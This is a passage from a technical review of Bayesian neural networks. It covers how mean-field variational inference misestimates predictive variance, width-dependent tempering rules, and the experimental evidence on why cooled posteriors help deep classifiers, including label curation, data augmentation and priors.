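Odgers and colleagues then construct a case in which the excess is much larger. Every input has P identical coordinates, so the data lie on a line through the input space, at an angle to all the axes. The data narrow the posterior in one direction, and the other P − 1 directions keep their prior variance. By symmetry, the mean-field variances are all equal. Each is the harmonic mean of the small variance in that one direction and P − 1 copies of the prior variance, so the prior variance dominates as P grows.

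Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the data precision along the line is 99. The exact variance along the line is then 0.01, while the mean-field variance is 1/(1 + 99/P) in every direction. The table gives the results for the two sizes tested, using these illustrative values and inputs of length 1.

| | P = 2 | P = 1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact variance along the data | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exact variance at right angles to the data | 1 | 1 |
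| Mean-field variance in every direction | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Full-tempering T that matches along the data | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Full-tempering T that matches at right angles | 50 | 1.10 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance along the data is 91 times the exact variance and barely below the prior variance of 1. It provably approaches the prior variance as the number of weights, P, goes to infinity if the lengths of the inputs stay bounded. If each input coordinate keeps its size as more are added, the data precision grows in proportion to P. The mean-field variance then converges to a value below the prior variance, but its ratio to the exact variance still grows without limit.

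Their experiment averaged the test NLL over 10,000 repetitions at each temperature, with full tempering. For test inputs on the same line as the training data, cooling from T = 1 improved the NLL at both sizes until the mean-field prediction closely matched the exact one. Further cooling made it worse, as the prediction approached that of the MAP weights alone, with no weight uncertainty. With 1,024 weights, the best temperature was much lower and the improvement much larger.

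Cooling too much also did less harm than cooling too little in the larger model. Adding a noise variance of 0.1 to the illustrative values shows why. The expected NLL is 0.315 for the exact posterior and 0.318 for the MAP weights. For the untempered mean-field posterior, it is 0.317 with two weights but 0.979 with 1,024. Removing all the weight uncertainty raises the NLL only slightly in this example because the correct variance from the weights is only 0.01, whereas the mean-field posterior with 1,024 weights adds 0.91.

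The results differed for test inputs at right angles to the data, where the exact posterior is as uncertain as the prior. With two weights, mean-field inference was overconfident there, and warming improved the NLL. With 1,024 weights, the mean-field variance was already close to correct, and the best temperature was about 1.

Cooling therefore corrects one error but introduces another. In the illustrative case with 1,024 weights, T = 0.011 corrects the variance along the data but reduces the variance at right angles to the data to 0.01, a hundredth of the exact value. A test set that resembles the training data would show the improvement but not the new error.

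### Regression on curves and real datasets

A linear model can fit curves if its inputs are first turned into features. Odgers and colleagues used radial basis functions, each a bump that responds to inputs near its centre. They fitted a wavy curve (the sinc function) with 16 bumps and again with 1,024. The exact predictions were almost the same in both cases, but the mean-field predictions matched them only with 16 bumps. With 1,024, the mean-field intervals were far too wide around the training data, and full cooling corrected them.

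They repeated the comparison with 500 bumps on several datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine learning data. They chose the noise variance, prior precision and bump width by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training outcomes after averaging over the prior. They sorted each dataset by one feature and split off part of it to create unusual test inputs, then divided the rest at random into a training set and an ordinary test set. They ran the whole procedure on 15 splits.

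For each split, they searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. The noise variance stayed fixed while the weight variance changed. They measured distance in five ways, including KL divergence in both directions and the squared difference between the variances. They applied these measures both to single test points and to the joint distribution of a whole test set, which includes the correlations between predictions.

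On the training and ordinary test sets, the best temperature was below 1 by every measure. It was always higher on the unusual test sets than on the ordinary ones, and often above 1 when the comparison used single points. This is evidence that the reversal also occurs on real inputs, where the data don't lie exactly on a line. It also shows that the average variance can be too high on held-out inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

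These comparisons measure closeness to the exact posterior, not calibration. If the assumed noise variance is too low, for example, the extra mean-field variance partly offsets that error, and cooling to match the exact posterior would make the predictions less well calibrated.

### The case for full tempering

Odgers and colleagues prefer full tempering because it leaves the mean-field posterior's correct mean unchanged. They argue that partial tempering shifts the mean, forcing a compromise between an accurate mean and an accurate variance.

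Their example shows that the compromise can be very small. When all the data lie on one line, partial tempering at T = 1/P restores the exact variance along that line, however much data there is. With the illustrative values and 1,024 weights, the exact posterior mean along the line is 0.99 times the least-squares estimate, and partial cooling to T = 1/1024 raises the factor to almost 1. If the least-squares estimate is 1, the mean moves by 0.01, a tenth of the posterior standard deviation. Both methods also produce the same variance in every other direction, because the mean-field variances are all equal. The objection matters more where the data are weak, because the prior then influences the mean more.

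Odgers and colleagues would generally use partial rather than full tempering when a cold posterior effect comes from data augmentation or from a wrong likelihood or prior. The earlier example of a weight whose true value lay far out in the prior is such a case, because only partial cooling made the mean more accurate.

Full tempering also loses its advantage if mean-field inference gets the mean wrong. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (2024) cites several empirical studies in which variational inference estimated the mean accurately but the variance poorly. But in a neural network, correct means for the weights do not guarantee a correct mean prediction.

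A network with one hidden unit and no nonlinearity has output b × a × x. Flipping the signs of both a and b doesn't change the output, so with a symmetric prior, the exact posterior mean of each weight is zero. The exact mean prediction is usually not zero, because a and b are correlated, so their product has a nonzero average. A mean-field posterior with the correct weight means would have a mean prediction of zero at every input, because it treats the weights as independent, and the average product of independent weights is the product of their averages. In practice, mean-field inference can settle on one of the two sign choices and make a useful prediction, but the linear theorem no longer guarantees that its mean is right.

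*The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* studies a wider version of this network, in which the untempered mean-field prediction gets both the mean and the variance wrong. Full tempering therefore has no correct mean to preserve, and the paper leaves open how it affects such networks.

### From linear models to deep networks

Odgers and colleagues give two reasons to expect similar behaviour in deep networks. The first is that the training loss curves sharply in a few directions of weight space and is nearly flat in most others. The data therefore determine the weights in only a few directions, which is the condition that causes the largest excess variance in linear regression.

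The second is a small experiment in which they trained two networks on a wavy curve with one input, using IVON, an optimiser for mean-field inference. Both networks had a depth of two, with widths of 16 and 512. Both networks' mean predictions fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider intervals around the training points. This matches the result with radial basis functions, except that there was no exact posterior to compare with. Widening a network can also broaden its exact posterior, depending on how the prior changes with width, so the experiment cannot show how much of the extra uncertainty came from the approximation. Their conference slides describe the extension to deep learning as a conjecture.

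The larger experiment by Cheng and colleagues provides indirect support, because cooling clearly helped both of their mean-field methods. It helped their Laplace approximation less consistently. That approximation keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which in linear regression gives exactly the mean-field posterior. Temperature had less effect on the particle methods, which do not assume independent weights.

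We would expect this pattern if the independence assumption inflates predictive variance, but the experiments did not compare that variance with an exact posterior's. The mean-field methods also performed worst even at their best temperatures. This suggests errors that a single temperature cannot correct, although limited tuning may have contributed.

Mean-field networks can be more confident than the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 fitted by mean-field inference made more confident predictions than long HMC runs on the same network at T = 1. The linear theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies to Gaussian regression, whereas a classifier turns its outputs into probabilities and can have a posterior with many peaks.

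Variance away from the data also depends on the architecture. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier proofs by Foong and colleagues about networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. With one hidden layer, a mean-field network cannot have high variance between two regions where its variance is low, so it may be overconfident in a gap between clusters of data. With two hidden layers and enough width, some mean-field posterior can approximate any desired mean and variance at every input.

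The second proof shows that a suitable posterior exists, but minimising the KL divergence may select a different one. Coker and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with certain activation functions, it selects one whose predictions return to those of the prior.

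## How much cooling a wide network needs

In linear regression, mean-field inference gets only the variance wrong, but in a network with a hidden layer it can get the mean wrong too. As the layer widens, the KL term of the variational objective can outweigh the data term, and the best mean-field approximation then predicts almost the same thing as the prior. Partial cooling reduces the weight of the KL term, and several papers propose rules for how the temperature should fall as width grows. In the one case with a full solution, the mean and the variance require different rules.

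### Why width favours the prior

Coker and colleagues study networks that divide the output of each hidden layer by √M, where M is the width. With this scaling, the prior predictions have about the same variance at every width. As the width grows, the exact posterior approaches that of a Gaussian process, which still depends on the data. The mean-field posterior's collapse to the prior therefore comes from the approximation.

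The proof starts from the fact that the prior is itself a mean-field distribution, so the best mean-field approximation must score at least as well as the prior on the variational objective. Its KL divergence from the prior therefore cannot exceed its improvement in expected log-likelihood over the prior. For a fixed dataset, this improvement has an upper bound that does not depend on width, because the likelihood cannot exceed its maximum and the expected log-likelihood under the prior converges to a finite value as the network widens.

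A limited KL divergence leaves little room to change the predictions. With a standard Gaussian prior, the KL divergence includes half the sum of the squared weight means, so it limits how far all the means together can move from zero. For one hidden layer and inputs x with d coordinates, the bound is

shift in mean prediction ≤ (2/3) × √((1 + ‖x‖²/d)/M) × KL

If the KL divergence is 10 and ‖x‖²/d is 1, the mean prediction can move by at most 0.094 at a width of 10,000 and 0.0094 at a width of one million. By a similar bound, the variance returns to its prior value as the width grows.

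These bounds are too loose to predict what happens at ordinary widths, but the effect appeared in experiments at much smaller widths than the bounds suggest. With two training outcomes of −1 and +1, networks wider than about 1,000 units had mean predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior mean. On several datasets, including two from the UCI repository, test error rose as the networks widened.

The theorem covers odd activation functions (φ(−z) = −φ(z)), such as tanh, but does not extend to ReLU. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a ReLU network about four million units wide still fitted, although the same network stayed close to the prior on the two-point dataset. Wider ReLU networks also fitted the other datasets less well, but it was unclear whether a return to the prior was the cause. Huix and colleagues prove a collapse that also covers ReLU and cross-entropy loss, partly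 because they divide the output by M instead of √M.

### Rules that depend on width

The proposed corrections all multiply the KL term by a temperature proportional to 1/M. In their image sweep, Huix and colleagues use the rule T = τn/M, where n is the number of data points and τ is a constant. *Law of Large Numbers for Bayesian two-layer Neural Network* (Descours, Huix and colleagues, 2023) weights the KL term by 1/M relative to the loss on a single data point, which is the same rule with τ = 1.

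Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, multiply the log-likelihood by D/n, where D is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples, which is partial tempering at T = n/D. They do this to learn settings such as the prior variance during training, without a validation set.

The effective number of data points, n/T, is M/τ under the first rule and D under the rule of Harvey and colleagues. Neither depends on the amount of data. Huix and colleagues therefore warn that their posterior does not concentrate as data are added, so its spread should not be read as ordinary Bayesian uncertainty.

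Both rules scale T with width in the same way, but their constants can differ greatly. For a network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no biases, trained on 50,000 points, the first rule with τ = 1 gives T = 50, which is strong warming. The second gives T = 50,000/785,000, or about 0.064.

### What the likelihood weight does to variance

Harvey and colleagues analyse linear regression on random cosine features, with a Gaussian approximation that has one variance shared by all the weights. If the function has a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is σ², the best shared variance is

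without the extra weight: D/(n/σ² + D)

with the likelihood multiplied by D/n: 1/(1/σ² + 1)

The first expression approaches the prior variance of 1 as D grows, and the second does not depend on D. With 20 data points, 1,024 weights and a noise variance of 0.1, the first is 0.84 and the second is 0.091.

The variance of the prediction is nearly the same at every input because all the weights share one variance and the feature vectors all have about the same length. The value of 0.091 matches the exact posterior's variance at an input observed once, with no other data nearby. That can be reasonable close to the training points, but far from them the variance should return to 1. In their toy regression, the weighted objective matched the exact posterior best near the data and underestimated the variance elsewhere.

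The extra weight also changes the mean. In this example T is about 0.02, so the mean is the same as in an untempered model that assumes a noise variance of 0.002 instead of 0.1. With the other settings fixed, the mean would pass very close to the noisy training outcomes. Harvey and colleagues learn the noise variance and the kernel settings at the same time, which may partly offset this.

They also fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In one comparison, with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 training images, test accuracy was 28.6% for the approximation selected using the usual objective and 87.3% for the one selected using the weighted objective. The table gives their ECE, in percent, averaged over three training sets.

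| Network | Objective | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | usual | 24.9 | 26.1 | 43.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | weighted | 11.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | usual | 59.7 | 43.9 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | weighted | 6.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The advantage is smallest with 50,000 images, where D/n is also smallest. But training adjusted the prior variances along with the weights, and the ECE figures do not separate errors in the mean from errors in the variance. The experiment is good evidence that the usual objective underfits large networks, but weaker evidence that T = n/D gives the right predictive variance.

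### Dividing by M or by √M

The effect of a temperature proportional to 1/M depends on how the network scales its output. Huix et al. and Descours et al. divide by M, so the output is an average over neurons whose priors do not depend on the width. Moving that average by a fixed amount requires a KL divergence proportional to M. The possible gain in log-likelihood stays limited, so a KL weight proportional to 1/M keeps the weighted KL term comparable to that gain.

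That balance concerns the fit and does not preserve predictive variance. When the M neurons are independent and each has bounded variance, the variance of their average shrinks as 1/M under both the prior and the mean-field posterior. The part of predictive variance that comes from uncertainty in the weights therefore approaches zero as such a network widens, at any of these temperatures.

Descours and colleagues prove that, with their KL weight, three training algorithms lead to the same limiting distribution of neurons. On a toy problem with 300 neurons, the remaining differences between the algorithms were in the variances. Their theorem is a law of large numbers, which describes averages, and they note that describing the fluctuations still requires a central limit theorem.

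Dividing by √M keeps the prior variance of the predictions from vanishing, so it is the more natural setting for asking whether tempering can restore the correct variance. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* answers this for a linear network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = sum over m of b_m (a_m · x)

where a_m holds the d input weights of neuron m and b_m is its output weight. The priors are Gaussians centred on zero, with variance 1/d for each input weight and 1/M for each output weight, which has the same effect as dividing by √M. The training inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1 in every coordinate.

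### Why the mean and the variance respond at different temperatures

Suppose the network has one input (d = 1) and the data support a slope of w. A mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so its average slope can be nonzero only if some weight means are nonzero. If one neuron has weight means a and b with ab = w, they add (a² + Mb²)/2 to the KL divergence, and this amount is at least √M|w|. Splitting the slope among several neurons does not lower this minimum.

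A posterior that allowed correlations could also give an average slope of w, with a much smaller KL divergence from the prior. It would need a correlation of w/√M between the two weights of every neuron, for a total divergence of about w²/2. For w = 1 and M = 10,000, the divergence is 100 for the mean-field posterior and 0.5 for the correlated one. The benefit to the likelihood is the same for both and does not grow with width, so the temperature must fall as 1/√M before it outweighs the mean-field posterior's penalty for moving its mean.

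Reducing the predictive variance increases the KL divergence even more. Each of the M neurons contributes about 1/M of this variance, so reducing the total requires narrowing the distributions of nearly all the output weights. Halving the variance of one output weight adds about 0.097 to the KL divergence, or about 966 for 10,000 neurons. If n/σ² = 2, halving the predictive variance raises the expected log-likelihood by only 0.5. The increase in KL divergence is proportional to M, so the temperature must fall in proportion to 1/M before the variance changes.

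The theorem covers every schedule of the form T = τ/M^c, with τ and c positive. Let R be the vector of least-squares coefficients. The threshold for the mean is

τ* = (n/σ²) × ‖R‖/√d

and the mean is exactly zero, at any width, whenever T is at least τ*/√M. The table gives the limits as M grows with the data fixed. The variances exclude observation noise.

| Schedule | Mean prediction | Predictive variance |
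|---|---|---|
| c < 1/2 | prior (zero) | prior |
| c = 1/2, τ ≥ τ* | prior (zero) | prior |
| c = 1/2, τ < τ* | (1 − τ/τ*) × least squares | prior |
| 1/2 < c < 1 | least squares | prior |
| c = 1 | least squares | between zero and prior, rising with τ |
| c > 1 | least squares | zero |

The exact posterior mean lies between zero and the least-squares prediction, and a suitable τ at c = 1/2 matches it. A suitable τ at c = 1 matches the exact variance, which lies between zero and the prior variance. No schedule matches both, because any cooling strong enough to reduce the variance has already brought the mean to the least-squares prediction.

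The τ that matches the variance depends only on n, σ² and d, while the τ that matches the mean also depends on the outcomes, through the size of the least-squares coefficients.

### The simulation

The paper checks these limits on one synthetic dataset with n = 40, d = 2, a noise variance of 20 and true slopes of 1.4 and −0.8. It computes the best mean-field posterior at widths from 16 to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) under eight schedules. All predictions are for the input (1, −1)/√2.

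For this dataset τ* is 2.908. Without tempering, the mean is exactly zero when √M is at least 2.908, so the data have no effect on the mean of a network with as few as nine hidden neurons. The noise is unusually strong here, and the width at which this happens grows as the square of n. With 100 times as many points and the same coefficients and noise, the mean would first be zero at about 85,000 neurons.

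At the largest width, the means and variances were within 0.01 of their theoretical limits, except the variances for c = 0.95 and c = 1.05. With c = 0.95, the variance should eventually return to the prior value of 0.5, but it first fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and had risen only to 0.356 at a width of 268 million. At the widths people use, small departures from c = 1 therefore matter little, and the value of T matters more than the exponent.

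According to the limiting formulas, a network of width 1,024 matches the exact mean at a temperature of about 0.045 and the exact variance at about 0.0026. The next table shows how this mismatch affects calibration. Its last column is the squared error of the mean prediction against the true function, averaged over noise and over true slopes drawn from the prior.

| Posterior | Mean in the simulation | Variance | Average squared error |
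|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.026 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prior | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c = 1/2, matched to the exact mean | 1.026 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 < c < 1 | 2.051 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c = 1, matched to the exact variance | 2.051 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| c > 1 | 2.051 | 0 | 0.5 |

Matching the exact variance makes the predictions overconfident, with an average squared error twice the stated variance. That variance is right for the exact posterior's mean, but here the mean follows the noise in the training data. Matching the exact mean makes the predictions underconfident, with a variance twice the average squared error. The schedules with c between 1/2 and 1 look calibrated only because n/σ² happens to equal d in this example, and their errors are twice those of the exact posterior.

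This is easy to miss in a single dataset. The true value at the test input is 1.556, so the least-squares prediction is too high by 0.50 and the exact posterior mean is too low by 0.53. The true slopes are larger than expected under the prior, which favours least squares here. Scoring the predictions against noisy outcomes would hardly help, because the two total predictive variances, 20.25 and 20.5, are nearly equal.

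In this network, the rule of Harvey and colleagues corresponds to c = 1 and τ = n/(d + 1), which is 13.3 for the simulated data. It gives the least-squares mean and a variance of about 0.41, above the exact value of 0.25. Because that mean has larger errors, the higher variance happens to be better calibrated than the exact variance would be.

### How far the result extends

These temperatures, tuned for variational inference, compensate for the mean-field approximation. They would be badly wrong for accurate Langevin or HMC sampling. If the exact posterior of the wide network in the simulation were partially tempered at T = 0.0026, its predictive variance would fall from 0.25 to about 0.0013.

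The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and a linear activation. It is unknown whether the two thresholds stay separate in deeper or nonlinear networks, though the collapse to the prior also occurs in networks with tanh units. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset as the width goes to infinity, whereas practitioners usually enlarge both together.

A single τ can match the exact variance in every direction because the training inputs are evenly spread, which makes that variance shrink by the same factor in each direction. If the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, with the same prior, one temperature generally could not match it everywhere. In a direction where the training inputs have no component, the exact variance keeps its prior value, but cooling at c = 1 still reduces the mean-field variance.

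The theorem describes the best possible mean-field posterior, which gradient training may not find. Setting every mean to zero always satisfies the equations for an optimum, even at temperatures where a better solution exists. The simulation reached that better solution only when one neuron started away from zero.

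## Whether and why deep classifiers are underconfident at temperature one

The very low temperatures that suit wide mean-field networks compensate for errors in the approximation. Langevin sampling avoids the mean-field assumption, but Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that cooling also improved classifiers fitted with it. Later experiments reproduced the improvement under some conditions but not others. Researchers have attributed the improvement to the labels, data augmentation, the prior and underfitting, and these explanations overlap.

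### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues used full tempering and gave every weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. They trained the ResNet-20 on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random flips and crops, and the CNN-LSTM on 20,000 IMDB reviews without augmentation.

| Network | Accuracy at T = 1 | NLL at T = 1 | Temperatures that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% | 0.358 | below about 0.1 |
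| CNN-LSTM, IMDB | 81.95% | 0.425 | best between about 0.01 and 0.2 |

The ResNet-20 reached 92.2% accuracy with ordinary training, four percentage points higher than with the posterior at T = 1. Cooled ensembles beat ordinary training, even at T = 0.0001. Cooling also lowered ECE and the Brier score for both networks.

One possible reason is that 27 networks are too few at T = 1, where their predictions differ most. Wenzel and colleagues checked this by extrapolating the NLL to an infinite number of networks. For the ResNet-20 it fell only from 0.358 to 0.341, which was still worse than the cooled posteriors. The best temperature also stayed below 1 when they varied the minibatch size from 32 to 256.

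Another possibility is that ordinary training benefits from its starting point and sampling destroys this benefit. To test this, they trained a network normally, sampled for 500 passes through the data, and then switched back to ordinary training. The network recovered its original accuracy, so sampling had not put good solutions out of reach.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on the same kinds of network, computing every gradient on the full training set. They used 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training. They used 40,960 of the images without augmentation, and replaced batch normalisation, which makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, with a layer that treats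 every image separately.

At T = 1, HMC reached 89.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.4% for ordinary training under the same conditions and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks. The exact posterior is therefore not inherently worse than ordinary training. But ordinary training with augmentation had reached 92.2% in the 2020 experiment, so removing augmentation to avoid the problem lowers accuracy considerably.

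Izmailov and colleagues ran their temperature sweep with HMC on IMDB but not on CIFAR-10. They tested six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 under full tempering, drawing 40 samples at each. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and NLL, while colder posteriors had slightly better ECE. They tested nothing between 0.3 and 1, so mild cooling might still help slightly.

This contradicts the 2020 result on IMDB, where neither team used augmentation. The earlier sampler's settings may explain part of the difference. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings at T = 1, they got 85.5% accuracy and an NLL of 0.35, much better than the published scores.

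The prior may matter too. Izmailov and colleagues used cross-validation to choose a prior variance of 1/40 for IMDB, compared with 1 in the earlier experiment. By Aitchison's conversion, cooling both the likelihood and the prior to T = 1/40 with a prior variance of 1 gives the same posterior as cooling only the likelihood to that temperature with a prior variance of 1/40. Some of the benefit that Wenzel and colleagues found could therefore have come from narrowing a prior that was too broad.

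### Are the predictions underconfident?

Calibration curves by Izmailov and colleagues give more direct evidence of underconfidence at T = 1 than a best temperature below 1 or a fall in ECE. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the confidence of the HMC predictions tended to be lower than their accuracy. The same was true of deep ensembles, mean-field networks and two Langevin samplers, but a single network trained in the ordinary way was very overconfident. A best temperature below 1 does not prove that a classifier is underconfident at T = 1, because cooling can also change which class it chooses. A fall in ECE does not prove it either, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy without showing its direction.

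The individual networks in the HMC sample were often overconfident. For some test images, one network gave the correct class a probability near 1 and another a probability near 0. The ensemble can therefore be underconfident even when most of its members are not, and cooling raises its confidence by making the members agree more.

Underconfidence alone does not justify cooling. In the IMDB sweep, colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated (lower ECE) but had worse accuracy and NLL.

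### Labels cleaner than the model assumes

Adlam and colleagues suggest that standard priors imply far more label noise than benchmark datasets contain. If people labeled a digit in MNIST or a photograph in CIFAR-10 a second time, they would almost always give the same label, but a typical prior over networks implies a good deal of disagreement between the two labels.

Their example is a two-class classifier whose logits (the outputs before conversion to probabilities) have independent Gaussian priors with variance c. With c = 1, the probability that two labels differ is about 37%. Raising c to 1,000 makes most networks extremely confident, but some still have nearly equal logits, so this probability falls only to 2%. Full cooling to T = 0.01 reduces it to about 0.4%.

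They also found a cold posterior effect with a Gaussian process classifier that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. When they trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, full cooling improved both accuracy and log-likelihood. This model involves no weight sampling or minibatch gradient noise, so these cannot be the only causes of the effect.

Aitchison offers a more specific account of how the labels become clean. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If a network gives the label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. That is the partially tempered likelihood at T = 1/S. With three labellers, a network that gives the label a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.729, and one that gives it 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.125. Their ratio rises from 1.8 to 5.8, so the agreement of three people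 is stronger evidence than one label. (An exact treatment would also model the discarded images.)

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested this account in two ways. First, they ran Wenzel's sampler without augmentation on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs) datasets. Both datasets were curated. CIFAR-10 labellers, for example, had instructions to reject images with two equally prominent objects. Yet T = 1 was close to optimal on both. Aitchison's model assumes unanimous agreement among labellers, which is about the strictest curation possible, so real curation should have a weaker effect than the model implies, and in these experiments it had no visible effect.

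They then curated data artificially by training a network on part of the data, drawing S labels for each remaining image from the network's predicted probabilities, and keeping only the images whose labels all matched. Curating only the training set produced no cold posterior effect, as Aitchison had also found, but curating the test set as well did. This is probably because the curated test set contained only easy images, on which a more confident classifier scores better, whereas extra confidence would be a mistake with ambiguous images still in the test set. Curation can therefore cause the effect, but these experiments do not show that it does so in the standard benchmarks.

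### How little one label tells a classifier

Kapoor and colleagues calculate how confident a classifier should become after seeing a single label. Suppose the prior over the class probabilities at one image is uniform, so that every combination of probabilities for the C classes is equally plausible. Under partial tempering, observing a label counts as 1/T observations, and the average probability of the observed class becomes

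(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

| Classes | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% | 92% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 50.5% |

With 100 classes, the model is only 2% confident in a label it has just seen. Real networks are much more confident than this, partly because they treat similar images alike. If 100 similar images share a label and the network must give them all the same probabilities, its confidence at T = 1 with ten classes is 101/110, or 92%. A single image at T = 0.01 gives the same confidence. The single-image calculation at T = 1 therefore describes the extreme case in which a network learns nothing about one image from any other.

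Kapoor and colleagues also propose a way to express confidence in the labels without tempering. Their noisy Dirichlet model multiplies the prior by an extra factor at every training image,

product over classes of f_c^(α − 1)

where f_c is the predicted probability of class c and α is a small positive number. When α is below 1, this factor favours networks that are confident in some class, without specifying which one. The average probability of the observed class becomes (1 + α)/(1 + Cα), which is 50.5% for 100 classes and α = 0.01, the same as partial tempering at T = 0.01. The factor applies only at the training images, so it does not directly demand confidence on unusual inputs.

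This model is numerically difficult, so they approximate it by regression on the logits. With α = 0.000001, the target is about −0.35 for the observed class and −20.7 for each of the others, with variances of about 0.69 and 13.8. (The formula in the paper exchanges α and 1, which would give every class almost the same target.)

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the usual likelihood did best at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model did about equally well at every temperature. This supports the idea that cooling compensates for a model that assumes noisy labels. But the approximation also replaces the usual classification loss with a squared error, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the extra factor.

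The exact version also lets a sampler keep pushing the logits apart, because when α is below 1 the factor grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. Marek, Paige and Izmailov clip the factor to prevent this. Their clipped prior performs nearly as well as a cold posterior, which suggests that a prior that favours confidence can produce most of the effect of cooling.

### Augmentation and the weight of each label

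The strongest experimental evidence concerns data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel's sampler on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, at T = 1 and T = 0.1.

| Augmentation | Normalisation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | batch | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| yes | per image | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
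| no | batch | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| no | per image | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped in every case with augmentation and hurt in every case without it, regardless of the type of normalisation. Augmentation improved the accuracy of the network with batch normalisation by only half a percentage point at T = 1, but by six points at T = 0.1. Each row of the table comes from a single chain at two temperatures, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not the best temperature.

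Wenzel and colleagues had already reported similar evidence in an appendix. When they removed augmentation and batch normalisation from the ResNet-20, the best accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.019, compared with 87.1% at T = 1. The NLL was almost identical, at 0.393 and 0.392 respectively. They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and relied on the text classifier, which had used no augmentation, as evidence for another cause.

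Kapoor and colleagues explain the mechanism. Suppose there are K altered versions t₁(x), …, t_K(x) of each image, and the sampler picks one at random whenever it uses the image. On average, its gradient is that of the likelihood

product over images and versions of p(y | t_j(x), w)^(1/K)

Each version therefore counts as 1/K of an observation. If the network's predictions for the versions were unrelated, this would be the same as partial warming to T = K on a dataset containing all the versions. In the single-image calculation with ten classes and ten versions, the confidence at T = 1 would fall from 18% to 11%.

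They illustrate this with a Gaussian process whose augmentations shift each input so far that its predictions for different versions of the same input are independent. As K rose from 1 to 10, the fit to the original data became smoother and less certain, exactly as it does under partial warming.

Partial cooling to T = 1/K restores the full weight of each version, but this is not always correct. If every altered image is identical to the original, the K copies contain one image's worth of information, and T = 1 is right. Real augmentations lie between identical copies and independent images. A flipped photograph of a dog teaches the network something, but much less than a photograph of another dog. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Bachmann and colleagues, likewise treats the temperature as a correction for miscounting dependent copies.

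If the wrong likelihood were the whole problem, a valid one should remove the need for cooling. Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks and the Cold Posterior Effect*, constructed a valid likelihood by averaging the network's predictions over the altered versions of an image before comparing the average with the image's label. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Nabarro's group still found a cold posterior effect with augmentation but none without it.

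That result weakens the simple version of the augmentation explanation, though a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly. Averaging the predictions counts each image's label only once, but the likelihood can still imply that the label is noisy. Noci and colleagues suggest that augmentation may instead belong in the prior. Flipping an image expresses the belief that a mirror image has the same class, which is a belief about functions rather than an additional observation.

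### Priors over weights

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior because the functions it produces look implausible. They drew ResNet-20 networks from a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and applied each to the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. Different networks favoured different classes, so the class probabilities averaged over 100 networks were close to uniform.

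Changing the variance of the prior, or scaling it by layer, did not remove the cold posterior effect. But the standard ResNet-20 setup included augmentation, so these tests could not separate the effect of a bad prior from that of augmentation. Kapoor and colleagues add that Wilson and Izmailov could fix the implausible class assignments by tuning the prior variance.

Without augmentation, the choice of prior mattered less. Izmailov and colleagues compared three priors with the same HMC sampler on IMDB at T = 1. The logistic prior has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so it allows large weights more often.

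| Prior | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 86.6% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 86.3% | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.304 | 0.024 |

They also found that a wide range of Gaussian prior variances worked well on both IMDB and CIFAR-10, though very small variances hurt performance. Their explanation is that a broad prior already makes each network confident, so broadening it further hardly changes the class probabilities.

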